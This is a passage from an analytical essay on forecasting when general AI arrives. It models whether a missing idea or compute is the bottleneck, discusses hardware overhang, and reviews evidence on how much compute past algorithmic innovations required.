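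The exponential curve, which Sandberg added in a later version, removes the floor, yet it delays the median date for emulation by half a century. A single exponential follows the slow long-run trend and misses the speedup after 2000, which the levelling curves can capture. The appendix therefore changes both the floor and the assumed pace of improvement. It addresses Hanson's complaint that emulation might never become affordable, but it does not test what happens if computing keeps getting cheaper at the recent pace, and it leaves the budget range unchanged.

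Sandberg could have fitted a faster exponential to recent years only, but he says a forecaster can get nearly any growth rate by choosing where the recent period starts. He expects faster growth to make scanning and neuroscience the limiting factors more often. His statement that other datasets and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically" seems inconsistent with a median that moves from 2064 to 2115.

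### An earlier attempt to combine the parts

*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) presented an earlier attempt to combine such components, a web application called The Uncertain Future. Users entered a probability distribution for each component of their view, including how long Moore's law would last, how much computation it takes to model a brain, and how likely a nuclear war is. The program combined these in a continuous-time Bayes net, a probabilistic model that specifies which variables influence which others over time.

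Two people who disagreed about the date could then look for the component that caused the disagreement. Rayhawk and colleagues also found that many users' main storyline accounted for less than half of their total probability once the program combined all the parts. They described the application as an early trial with many simplifications.

### Where brain emulation stands now

Hardware is the last requirement to be met in most of Sandberg's successful scenarios, but since 2014 it has moved ahead of the others. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that a modern graphics processor could emulate the brain of the worm *C. elegans* or the fruit fly. A moderately detailed human emulation would need a cluster comparable to xAI's Colossus, one of the largest AI data centres, though memory and the connections between chips might still limit it.

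Scanning and neuroscience are much further behind. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates that scanning one human brain would cost around $100 billion with today's electron microscopes, or perhaps $4 billion with an optimised form of light microscopy. According to the memo, the critical uncertainty is the rules by which neurons change over hours and days. Max Schons, quoted in the memo, expects the first human emulation by the late 2040s, with error bars of 20 to 50 years.

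These estimates don't rule out hardware as the limiting factor. Most of them leave out learning, and according to the memo, a more detailed model of each neuron could take about 100 times as much compute. If emulation needs that much detail, or detail at the level of molecules, hardware could be what limits it.

### Warning and overhang

In Sandberg's scenarios where hardware comes last, researchers emulate smaller animals first and then wait for machines powerful enough to emulate a human brain, so everyone else has plenty of warning. When neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough can be sudden, perhaps after the field has seemed stalled for so long that most people have stopped watching it.

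A late breakthrough also leaves an overhang, which is the compute available beyond the threshold when the idea is found. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses a closely related definition, in which an overhang exists if there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when the software arrives, so that many can exist almost at once. If the software comes first, the early systems are expensive and therefore rare.

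Sandberg measures overshoot, the number of emulations that $1 million can run when emulation becomes possible. When hardware arrives last, the figure lies between 0.001 and 1, because the project can only just afford one emulation, at a cost between $1 million and $1 billion. When scanning or neuroscience arrives last, it can be far larger. The densest half of his results stays below 1,000, but the top quarter reaches several billion and the top tenth reaches 10^16. The most extreme cases combine a brain that is unexpectedly easy to simulate with a very late breakthrough, and Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them.

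The basic model produces the same kind of extremes. In the running example, if the idea binds, the median wait after year 5 is 9.9 years. Training compute grows by 0.6 OOMs a year, so it is by then about 5.9 OOMs above the threshold, nearly a millionfold. More generally, if the idea binds,

P(overhang > R) = R^(−λ/g)

where g is the continuous growth rate of compute, here about 1.38 a year. The chance of an overhang above a thousandfold is 70%, and above a billionfold it is still 35%. Such figures follow from letting compute grow fourfold a year for decades, which it may well not do. If growth stopped five years after compute passed the threshold, the overhang could never exceed a thousandfold.

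An idea that makes learning much more efficient might reveal a large existing overhang. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates, very roughly, that language models learn 100,000 times less efficiently than people do, measured by the computation a brain has used by adulthood. If one idea closed that whole gap, it would have the same effect as more than eight years of growth in training compute at the example's rate.

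### Shulman and Sandberg on a software-limited transition

The classic argument about these consequences starts from older hardware forecasts. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a claim that Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge made in various forms. The claim is that computers will cheaply exceed the brain's processing power within decades, that the software will follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. The step from hardware to software is the doubtful one.

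Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their conference talk, points out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable improvement in machine intelligence. Perhaps AI needs rare insights that come one after another, and adding researchers can't speed them up much. Sandberg's example is that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't do better than 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten.

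If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its developers can afford. They will have little left to run more copies or faster ones, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the obstacle, hardware will already have improved past the necessary level. Developers can then run many copies at once, or much faster ones, and AI research might accelerate abruptly. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early transition would be fairly gradual and a late one sharp, and that it is hard to make a coherent case for a late, smooth transition.

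In Sandberg's 2014 model, brain emulation tends to arrive later when hardware is the last requirement met than when neuroscience is, because some scenarios have very high computing requirements or hardware that barely meets them. The 2010 conclusion that a late arrival implies a hardware overhang holds only if hardware passes the human level on schedule.

The claim that compute-bound arrival means few copies is also weaker for systems that need training. An emulation needs only enough hardware to run one brain, so a project at the limit of its budget gets one copy. With current AI methods, training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. The pseudonymous LessWrong contributor devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, argues that hardware able to train a general AI of this kind could run millions of copies. In the running example, training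 with 10^30 FLOP over 100 days needs hardware that performs about 10^23 FLOP per second. If one copy needs 10^15 FLOP per second, the figure Davidson used for the brain, that hardware could run about 100 million copies. Under compute-bound arrival, the developer of such a system could therefore run many copies of it, but still couldn't train a much larger successor straight away.

Abundant hardware is only one possible cause of a sudden transition. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) lists two others: AI that quickly develops faster hardware, and AI that quickly develops better AI software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the software route could produce far more advanced systems within months even if computing power stayed fixed, although limited compute for experiments might prevent this.

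However, a large overhang may do less than its size suggests. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the prediction of an intelligence explosion. According to a summary of his paper, he points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction. This counts against the idea that a thousand times the hardware makes a system a thousand times as intelligent, but it counts less against running a thousand copies. Shulman and Sandberg's argument does limit the value of copies. If the next discoveries also have to come one after another, a million artificial researchers will meet the same obstacle that 10,000 human ones did. Faster copies would help more, until they had to wait for experiments.

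*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how spare compute affects the step from general AI to superintelligence. In one illustration, superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of general AI, and the effective physical supply grows by 0.25 a year. If that growth compounds continuously, infrastructure that starts with eight times the compute general AI needs takes about 10 years to reach the superintelligence level. If it starts with only twice what general AI needs, it takes about 16 years. Extra hardware at the start saves no time if the software takes longer than the hardware to reach the level superintelligence needs.

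### Whether to shrink the overhang

An overhang also affects who can build general AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that cheap hardware would let more organisations create superintelligent AI, possibly even small teams with low budgets. It considers whether large, well-funded developers should buy frontier hardware so that one of them builds superintelligent AI first, but warns that this might speed up AI and leave less time to make it safe.

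The plan works only if compute is the limiting factor. If the idea is missing, buying more hardware adds to the overhang that will exist when someone finds it. To shrink the overhang in that case, researchers would have to find the idea sooner or hardware would have to improve more slowly. Sandberg considered both options in 2010. He thought finding the idea sooner would be very hard, and he doubted that anyone would want slower hardware progress. He also suggested trying to develop brain emulation early, while hardware still limited it, though he recognised that neuroscience might cause the same delay and overhang.

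Some people go further and argue for advancing AI as fast as possible, so that the most capable systems always use a large share of the world's computing power and no single breakthrough makes it possible to suddenly run thousands of them. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, calls this suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to align such systems. Avoiding a sudden jump would help little if developers could not control the systems they built gradually.

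### Telling the two cases apart

Researchers can test whether compute is the obstacle by trying the method on a smaller version of the problem, such as Sandberg's small animals. If compute is the obstacle, the method should work there. Researchers have had the complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades, and simulating its brain takes little compute, yet they still cannot emulate it faithfully. The best current simulation reproduces basic movement but cannot learn. A larger computer would not fix that, so at least for the worm, something other than compute is missing. Small-scale tests can mislead, though, if the missing idea helps only in very large systems.

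Giving a system more time is another way to test whether it lacks compute or an idea. An emulation that runs at a tenth of normal speed needs about a tenth of the computing power, as Sandberg notes, so a team that lacked only hardware could demonstrate a slow one early. Developers of general AI can likewise let a system work for longer, or train it for longer on the same chips. If they lack only compute, slow or very expensive demonstrations should come before affordable general AI. If an ability stays absent however long they run the system, that suggests a missing idea.

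A useful indicator tracks an ability that people on the insight side say is missing. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a post from January 2025, lists continuous learning and practical work without clear right answers among the areas that need breakthroughs, and separates them from mathematics and programming, where success is easy to check. One indicator it proposed was clearly superhuman scores on very difficult benchmarks such as FrontierMath. That indicator is now out of date, because QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that AI systems had solved every problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier. This is strong evidence that progress in mathematics did not stall, but much weaker evidence about learning on the job.

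The same post counts breakthroughs, which gives a rough estimate of the discovery hazard. It counts one major breakthrough in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of late 2024, and suggests that general AI within three or four years would require at least one a year. If three more were necessary and they kept arriving once every two years, they would take six years on average. One breakthrough is very little to base a rate on, and people may disagree about what counts as a breakthrough.

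## Cheaper experiments and the rate of discovery

In the running example, the discovery hazard stays at 7% a year however much compute researchers have. That is hard to believe, because the compute they need for experiments gets cheaper every year.

The hazard might depend on how much compute researchers have, or on how fast that amount is growing. A forecaster can hardly distinguish these two assumptions while compute grows steadily, but once growth slows, they can lead to forecast dates nearly twenty years apart.

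### Spending that buys a higher hazard

Economists have long modelled races between firms to invent something first, in which a firm's hazard of finishing depends on its spending. In an early version, Loury's *Market structure and innovation* (1979), each of several identical firms invests a sum x and gets a random completion date. The chance that a firm has finished by time t is 1 − e^(−h(x)t), where h(x) is the hazard. The first firm to finish takes the whole prize. Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulate this model and describe the prize as a known, perpetual flow of rewards.

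The date of the invention depends only on the combined hazard. The hazards of independent searches add up, so four firms with 2% a year each give the field 8%. But firms often try the same approaches, and then the fourth adds much less than the first. This is one reason to expect that ten times the spending would raise the hazard less than tenfold.

Doraszelski (2003) calls such models memoryless because what a firm has learned from past research doesn't affect its current efforts. This follows from the exponential distribution of completion dates. If the search for the missing idea were memoryless, ten years of failed experiments would leave researchers exactly as far from it as when they started, which seems too pessimistic. But treating the hazard rate as known is optimistic, because it means assuming that the invention is possible.

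The case for tying AI progress to compute goes back to Hans Moravec. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. In *Power and Presence* (1998), a book chapter, he likewise wrote that the growth of computing power determines how quickly intelligent machines arrive.

Moravec's statement is about performance, so it does not establish that ideas follow cheap computing. Performance could improve because the same program does better on a faster machine, or because researchers with faster machines find better programs. Only the second effect bears on the discovery hazard, and a forecaster cannot tell how much it contributed from a record of performance rising alongside hardware.

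### A hazard that follows the level of compute

A simple way to let compute matter is to make the hazard a power of it. Let C be experiment compute, C0 the amount researchers have today, and λ0 today's hazard:

λ(t) = λ0 × (C/C0)^α

In this model, which we call the level model, the exponent α sets how much extra experiments help. If α is 0, they make no difference and the hazard stays at 7%. If α is 1, a tenfold increase in compute raises the hazard tenfold. The same increase raises the hazard by 26% if α is 0.1 and doubles it if α is 0.3.

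Suppose that experiment compute grows as fast as training compute does in the running example, by 0.6 OOMs (roughly fourfold) a year. The hazard then grows exponentially at the rate αg, where g is 1.38, the continuous growth rate of compute. Standard probability puts the chance that the idea is still missing after t years at e^(−H), where H is the hazard accumulated up to then:

H = λ0 × (e^(αgt) − 1) / (αg)

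The median wait is the time at which H reaches 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Solving for that time gives

median = ln(1 + αg × 0.69/λ0) / (αg)

When α is 0.1, αg is 0.138, and the median is ln(1 + 0.138 × 9.9) / 0.138, or 6.2 years. The table uses three illustrative values of α and a threshold of 10^30 FLOP, which training compute reaches in year 5.

| α | Hazard in year 5 | Median wait for the idea | Idea arrives last | Median arrival of general AI |
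|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 9.9 years | 70% | 9.9 years |
| 0.1 | 14% | 6.2 years | 60% | 6.2 years |
| 0.3 | 56% | 3.9 years | 31% | 5 years |

(The 56% is a continuous rate. If it stayed there for a year, the chance of finding the idea in that year would be about 43%.)

Even an α of 0.1 cuts the median wait by more than a third. At that value, researchers would need a thousand times as much compute to double their hazard, but compute grows that much in five years in this example. With α at 0.3, compute replaces the idea as the likely bottleneck, because researchers will probably find the idea before year 5 and then have to wait for a large enough machine. The two conditions are equally likely to be met last when α is about 0.18.

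The overhang also shrinks. When the idea comes last, the median overhang falls from nearly a millionfold with a constant hazard to a little under 200-fold with α at 0.1 and about fourfold with α at 0.3, because by year 5 the hazard is so high that the idea is usually found soon.

In the version with an uncertain threshold, the median time to having both the idea and the compute falls from 12.9 years to 10.1 with α at 0.1 and to 8.4 with α at 0.3. A forecast based on compute alone gives a median of 8.3 years. So someone who firmly believes an idea is missing can still arrive at almost the compute-only median, if experiments speed up discovery enough.

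The formula can't hold indefinitely. With α at 0.3, the hazard in year 10 is about 4.4 a year, which means an average wait of less than three months. No research programme works that fast if researchers have to run each experiment and understand the result before designing the next. A more realistic version would cap the hazard. The cap would hardly affect the results for α at 0.1, where the hazard in year 10 is still only 0.28 a year.

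Nobody has measured α for an undiscovered idea. The available measurements are of how much compute past ideas needed, and they are only indirect evidence about α.

### A hazard that follows the growth of compute

Perhaps researchers given a larger machine soon try most of the promising experiments it makes possible, and then have to wait for the next one. In that case discoveries come with new compute, and merely keeping the old machines running brings few of them. The simplest version gives every additional OOM of compute the same chance of revealing the idea:

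λ(t) = b × (OOMs of compute added per year)

In the running example, the hazard is 7% a year and growth is 0.6 OOMs a year, so b is 0.117, which gives an 11% chance of discovery per OOM. We call this the growth model.

As long as compute keeps growing at 0.6 OOMs a year, the growth model gives the same forecast as a constant hazard. But in the growth model, the chance that the idea is still missing depends only on how many OOMs of compute researchers have added, and after N OOMs it is e^(−0.117N). The running example needs three more OOMs to reach the threshold, so there is a 70% chance that the idea comes last, whether those OOMs take five years or fifty.

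In the level model, the pace of compute growth does matter. If compute grew half as fast and took ten years to reach the threshold, researchers would spend twice as long at each level of compute. With α at 0.1, the chance that the idea comes last would fall from 60% to 36%. Slower hardware growth makes the idea more likely to come first, but only if researchers can still make discoveries on the machines they already have.

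Davidson's report on semi-informative priors contains the most developed version of the growth model. He treats each 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system as a trial, and every trial has the same unknown chance of success. He uses the largest training run as a proxy for all the compute that AI research has ever used, which would be the ideal measure but is harder to estimate and forecast.

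These are trials of general AI as a whole. A larger run might succeed because it crosses the compute threshold or because researchers learn something new by building it, and Davidson does not separate the two. His percentages therefore already account for both the missing idea and the compute, so multiplying them by the probability of having enough compute would count compute twice.

To set the chance per trial, he asks how many doublings of the largest training run are worth one doubling of all the researcher-years so far. He calls this exchange rate X and estimates it from the 44-fold efficiency gain that Hernandez and Brown measured in image classifiers. Researcher-years roughly doubled over the same seven years, and a factor of 44 is about 5.5 doublings, so X is about 5.5, though he uses 5.

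The table gives his probabilities of general AI by 2036 for three values of X. The columns differ in how much the largest training run costs by then.

| X | $100 million | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 7% | 13% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 8.1% |

A little arithmetic reproduces the figures for X = 5. Davidson starts from a chance of 1 in 300 for an ordinary year of research, which means even odds of success after about 300 years. He takes 4.3% a year as the typical growth of a research field, and 300 years at that rate is about 18.2 doublings of researcher-years. With X at 5, those are worth 91 doublings of compute, or 27.4 OOMs, so before any failures he would have expected even odds of general AI within that much growth.

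He starts counting at one dollar's worth of compute in 1956. By 2020 the largest run had grown by 17.7 OOMs, eleven from cheaper computing and the rest from larger budgets. He expected cheaper computing to add another two OOMs by 2036. A budget of $100 million adds 1.3 more, for a total of 3.3. The chance of success in those 3.3 OOMs is 3.3 / (27.4 + 17.7 + 3.3), or about 7%. A budget of $100 billion adds three more OOMs, and the same calculation gives just over 12%, close to the 13% in his table.

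Davidson notes that X = 5.5 may be too low, because the image-classifier result leaves out other things researchers contribute, such as new architectures. That omission is serious here, because the missing idea would be a contribution of this kind. Someone who thinks general AI needs such an idea should use a higher X, which makes each OOM of compute count for less and lowers the forecast. On the other hand, fast growth in compute can raise the forecast a lot even when the starting chance is low. With a starting chance of only 1 in 3,000 a year, the probability by 2036 is 0.5% when trials are calendar years, but 8.1% when they are increases in compute, X is 1 and the budget reaches $100 billion.

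Developers have already passed his lower case, spending more than $100 million on single training runs a decade before the date he gave. The lower case is equivalent to about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-3 used 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and six years of fourfold annual growth, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate for the largest runs, would raise that to about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

This does not simply raise the forecast to the figure for $100 billion. If the largest run now uses about 10^27 FLOP, researchers have gone through 3.5 of the 6.3 OOMs in the upper case without reaching general AI. The chance of success in the remaining 2.8 OOMs is a little over 5%. Most of the fall from 12% comes from having fewer trials left, and only a small part from the evidence that general AI is harder than it looked. A forecaster who expects budgets to pass $100 billion by 2036 has more OOMs left and should give a higher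 probability.

Davidson also tried a version with an upper limit. It spreads 80% of the probability evenly across the OOMs from 10^21 FLOP, his figure for debugging a brain-sized system, to 10^41, Cotra's figure for repeating evolution. The other 20% is the chance that even 10^41 is too little. This gives a 15% chance of general AI by 2036 in the lower case and 29% in the upper. In this version, each failure makes the next OOM more likely to succeed, because less of the range remains, while in his main model each failure makes the next OOM less likely to succeed. A constant 11% chance per OOM lies between the two. Which version a forecaster prefers depends on whether she thinks some amount of compute would almost certainly be enough. If she believes an idea is missing, she would put that amount very high or doubt that it exists.

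### What a slowdown does to each forecast

Suppose that after year 5 in the running example, compute growth drops from 0.6 OOMs a year to 0.15 (about 41% a year). Training compute has just reached the threshold at that point, so only the idea can still be missing.

In the level model, the hazard does not drop, because researchers keep the compute they have. With α at 0.1, it is 14% in year 5 and keeps rising, but more slowly. In the growth model, the hazard immediately falls to a quarter of its former value, because compute is growing a quarter as fast.

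| | Level model, α = 0.1 | Growth model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard just before the slowdown | 14% | 7% |
| Hazard just after it | 14% | 1.75% |
| Hazard in year 15 | 20% | 1.75% |
| Idea found by year 15 | 89% | 41% |
| Median date of the idea | year 6.3 | year 24.6 |

Without the slowdown, the median would have been 6.2 years in the level model and 9.9 years in the growth model. The slowdown adds about a month to the median in the level model and almost fifteen years in the growth model.

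When the threshold is uncertain, a slowdown also delays the arrival of enough compute. The median time to having both the idea and enough compute rises from 10.1 to 19.5 years in the level model, and from 12.9 to 36.5 years in the growth model. Most of the nine-year delay in the level model comes from waiting for larger machines, since the idea is 91% likely to have been found by about year 16.

If compute stopped growing, the growth model would give no chance of ever finding the idea. This result is too extreme to take literally, because researchers do sometimes notice things on old machines. The level model is also hard to believe in this case, because it implies that researchers who have spent thirty years with the same computers are as likely to make the discovery in the next year as they were in the first.

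### Why ideas might track the growth of compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how a compute slowdown would affect AI progress in general. They measure progress by the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months.

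Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on the effective compute used in training. Algorithmic efficiency, A, improves according to a standard equation from the economics of ideas, with experiment compute, E, as the only input:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^γ

The exponent γ says how much extra experiments help, much as α does in the level model. If β is positive, each further percentage improvement is harder to get than the one before. With a fixed amount of experiment compute, researchers would go on improving algorithms, but by a smaller and smaller percentage each year. To keep up a steady percentage, they need experiment compute to keep growing. In the long run,

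growth rate of A = (γ/β) × growth rate of E

The equation starts from the level of compute, but progress ends up following the growth of compute because ideas are assumed to get harder to find. When compute growth changes, algorithmic progress moves gradually to its new rate, with a half-life of months at the current growth of compute and somewhat longer in a slowdown.

This gives a reason to take the growth model seriously, and also shows when it applies. If the missing idea is one of a series of increasingly difficult improvements that researchers have to make in order, the chance of finding it in a given year should follow the rate of algorithmic progress, and so the growth of compute. If the idea is a separate problem that stays equally hard whatever else researchers discover, the level model fits better. Sutskever's principle of human learning could fit either model. He thinks brains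 already use it, which makes it sound like a problem of fixed difficulty, but researchers may need other advances before they can recognise it.

Training compute and experiment compute have grown together, so Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of total research compute. If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would also grow half as fast.

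They test part of this theory on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers trained models of several sizes with nearly the same algorithms, so differences between the models mostly reflect compute. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explains about 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and about 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model divided its compute between size and data.

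The fit is good, but it covers only two model families, and the trend flattens somewhat at the top. The researchers estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and they measured the Llama models directly but less carefully than METR usually does. More importantly, the test covers only the effect of training compute when algorithms stay the same. It does not show whether experiment compute drives the discovery of better algorithms, which is the part of the forecasting model that matters for a missing idea.

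Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which imply growth close to the historical rate until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards. They forecast that this slowdown will delay AI with a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033 at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI makes less of the progress they require before growth slows.

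The delay could be longer if each further order of magnitude of training compute brings a smaller gain. Under that assumption, the modeled delay in reaching a one-week time horizon rises from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model changes the results little. With estimates for OpenAI's staff, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

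The model deliberately excludes what the paper calls a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. In the model, only experiment compute limits algorithmic progress, so extra research labour, including labour by AI systems, cannot speed it up. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts hold only if experiment compute really is the bottleneck, or until such an acceleration begins.

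Newer data also cast doubt on the assumption that time horizons grow at a constant rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a later correction lowered the values for recent models. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. If compute growth has not sped up to match, something besides compute is driving time horizons, and the effect of a compute slowdown is less certain than the forecast suggests.

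### Whether the yearly chance collapses after 2030

The same disagreement underlies a common argument that general AI will come either by about 2030 or much later. Companies can't keep multiplying their compute at the current rate, because training runs would soon cost hundreds of billions of dollars and then trillions, and because power plants and chip factories take years to build. The number of AI researchers can't keep doubling every few years either. So if the present boom doesn't produce general AI, the chance of it arriving in any later year is much smaller.

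Tsvi Benson-Tilsen disputes this in the written dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* His opponent initially gives roughly even odds that AI will be rapidly improving itself without limit by 2029. The opponent thinks the yearly chance of superintelligence "plummets" after 2030, partly because the money for ever larger clusters runs out. Reaching 2030 without dramatic results would also be some evidence that deep learning is the wrong approach.

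Benson-Tilsen argues that a forecaster who doesn't know whether AI needs a small improvement in algorithms, a moderate one, or a great deal of new work should spread the probability over all three. He doesn't see why AI should need either one more order of magnitude of compute or several more decades, with so little probability in between. The yearly chance of AI arriving might decline, but it shouldn't fall sharply at a particular date.

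He himself thinks that general intelligence needs several algorithmic ideas, and that nobody has shown that researchers already have most of them. He thinks such ideas take deep context and a long struggle. Most people never have such an idea, so giving researchers ten times as much spare time would not produce these ideas ten times as fast. He puts the chance that the kind of work OpenAI does leads to general AI by 2030 at under 4%.

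His opponent replies that research fields differ. Programmers often make an algorithm 10 or 100 times faster just by working on it, and AI researchers can learn quickly because they can try something and see whether it works. He also thinks a shortage of ideas has slowed AI less than the work of building them. A professor's design for a cognitive system might take several generations of graduate students thirty years to implement.

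Benson-Tilsen's view is close to a level model with a very small α. Extra resources barely raised the hazard during the boom, so it can't fall much afterwards. The hazard would collapse after 2030 only under something like the growth model. With the slowdown in the running example, the growth model gives a 30% chance of finding the idea in the first five years and, if researchers haven't found it by then, an 8% chance in the next five. The level model with α at 0.1 gives 40% and 53%.

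When compute growth slows, the yearly chance of general AI can fall even if the discovery hazard doesn't, because larger machines arrive more slowly. With the uncertain threshold, a constant discovery hazard of 7% and the same slowdown after year 5, the hazard of general AI falls by about half at the slowdown, from 3.7% to 1.9% a year. It then climbs slowly as it becomes more likely that the idea has already been found and only a large enough machine is missing. Under the growth model, in which discovery depends on new compute, the hazard falls by about three-quarters, from 3.7% to 0.9%.

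Compute alone can't explain the whole collapse in the opponent's yearly chance of superintelligence, though. He says that if only the size of training runs changed by July 2030, growing 568-fold as he expects, he would put the chance of superintelligence at no more than 10%. Most of his early probability must therefore come from new ideas, and the yearly chance would collapse only if those ideas became much rarer when the boom ended. He says that talent and other resources would leave along with the money, which makes this more plausible. But by the end of the dialogue he has lowered his estimate to about 30%.

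Even in the growth model, the hazard drops sharply only if growth slows sharply on a known date. Companies will reach limits on money, power and chips at different times, and ideas from the boom years will take time to develop. If growth is equally likely to slow at any time between year 2 and year 8, the average hazard falls gradually from 7% to 1.75% over those six years.

The level model also produces a gradual decline when the forecaster is uncertain about the hazard. Suppose the initial estimate is 7%, with uncertainty described by a gamma distribution of shape 1, as in the earlier example, and α is 0.1. Growing compute raises the expected hazard to about 9% by year 5. After the slowdown, further years of failure lower the estimate faster than the extra compute raises it, and by year 15 the hazard is about 6%. It therefore falls by a third over ten years, whereas in the growth model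 it falls by three-quarters immediately.

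## Evidence on how far new ideas depend on compute

The best available evidence about α comes from studies of how much compute went into the ideas that AI developers use today.

The studies are easy to misread because an idea can depend on compute in three ways. Researchers need some compute to find the idea. They may need more to convince whoever controls the larger machines that it works. Even a proven idea may make little difference until developers can use it in much larger systems.

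In the joint model, the discovery hazard depends on the compute needed to find an idea, and also on the compute needed to demonstrate it if nobody would recognise it without a demonstration. The compute needed to make the idea useful is part of the threshold. Someone could find an idea in an afternoon on one computer, but it could be nearly useless until machines are a thousand times larger. That history would suggest a high threshold and a small α.

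### Advances that pay off only in large models

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025) claims that the largest advances in language models needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate". He attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gains to advances that help only at scale.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, including Josephson, 2025), the research behind the post, measures an advance by its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, the gain is 3. An advance is compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or even does harm, until the system is large.

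They use published results to classify seven advances, four of them as compute-dependent. One is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with a gain of 20 to 50. The others are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, and sparse attention and multi-query attention, which change how a transformer relates words to each other. The three compute-independent advances have smaller gains. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which encode the order of the words, each have a gain of about 1.7. FlashAttention saves time but hardly any FLOP.

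Sanderson and colleagues then tested five of the seven changes in small language models of two sizes. A gain below 1 means the change wasted compute.

| | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The three compute-independent advances together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

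The two compute-dependent advances did better in the larger model, as expected, though neither produced a gain even there. The other results fit the classification badly, because the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent advances fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two small models also provide limited evidence about systems thousands of times larger.

The bigger problem is that this evidence concerns the benefits of advances, not the compute needed to develop them. Sanderson and colleagues say that their labels describe where an advance brings its main benefits, and that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent advances in small experiments. Josephson's claim about what the advances needed for their development goes further than the labels do. In the LessWrong discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a commenter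 objected that the original papers on the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention used only about 10^19 FLOP, roughly an hour's work for one modern AI chip. That was seven orders of magnitude less than the largest training runs at the time, and the researchers had probably noticed the benefits in even smaller runs.

The commenter adds that multi-query attention saves memory when people use the finished model and was never meant to reduce the compute used in training. An engineer can calculate the memory saving in advance for a model of any size.

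In his post, Josephson answers one version of this objection, Davidson's argument that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He replies that the experiments leading companies now call small use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, far more than most researchers had a few years ago. He could be right about those companies, which publish little about their experiments.

### What the ideas in current models cost to find

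Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined more systematically how much compute it takes to discover new ideas. He listed 36 innovations used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers describe their training in detail. Pretraining is the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, he added up the compute used for every experiment in the paper that introduced it.

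Nine of the 36 ideas took almost no computation, mostly because they do the same arithmetic faster, and a short test can confirm that the answer is unchanged. Some still required a lot of hardware. One method for spreading a training run over many chips briefly used the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023.

Barnett asks how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. Counting the entries in his catalogue gives these figures:

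| Limit on the compute behind each innovation | Innovations within the limit |
|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 11 of 36 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 14 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 |

A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations studied, as would a hardware limit of eight H100 GPUs. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

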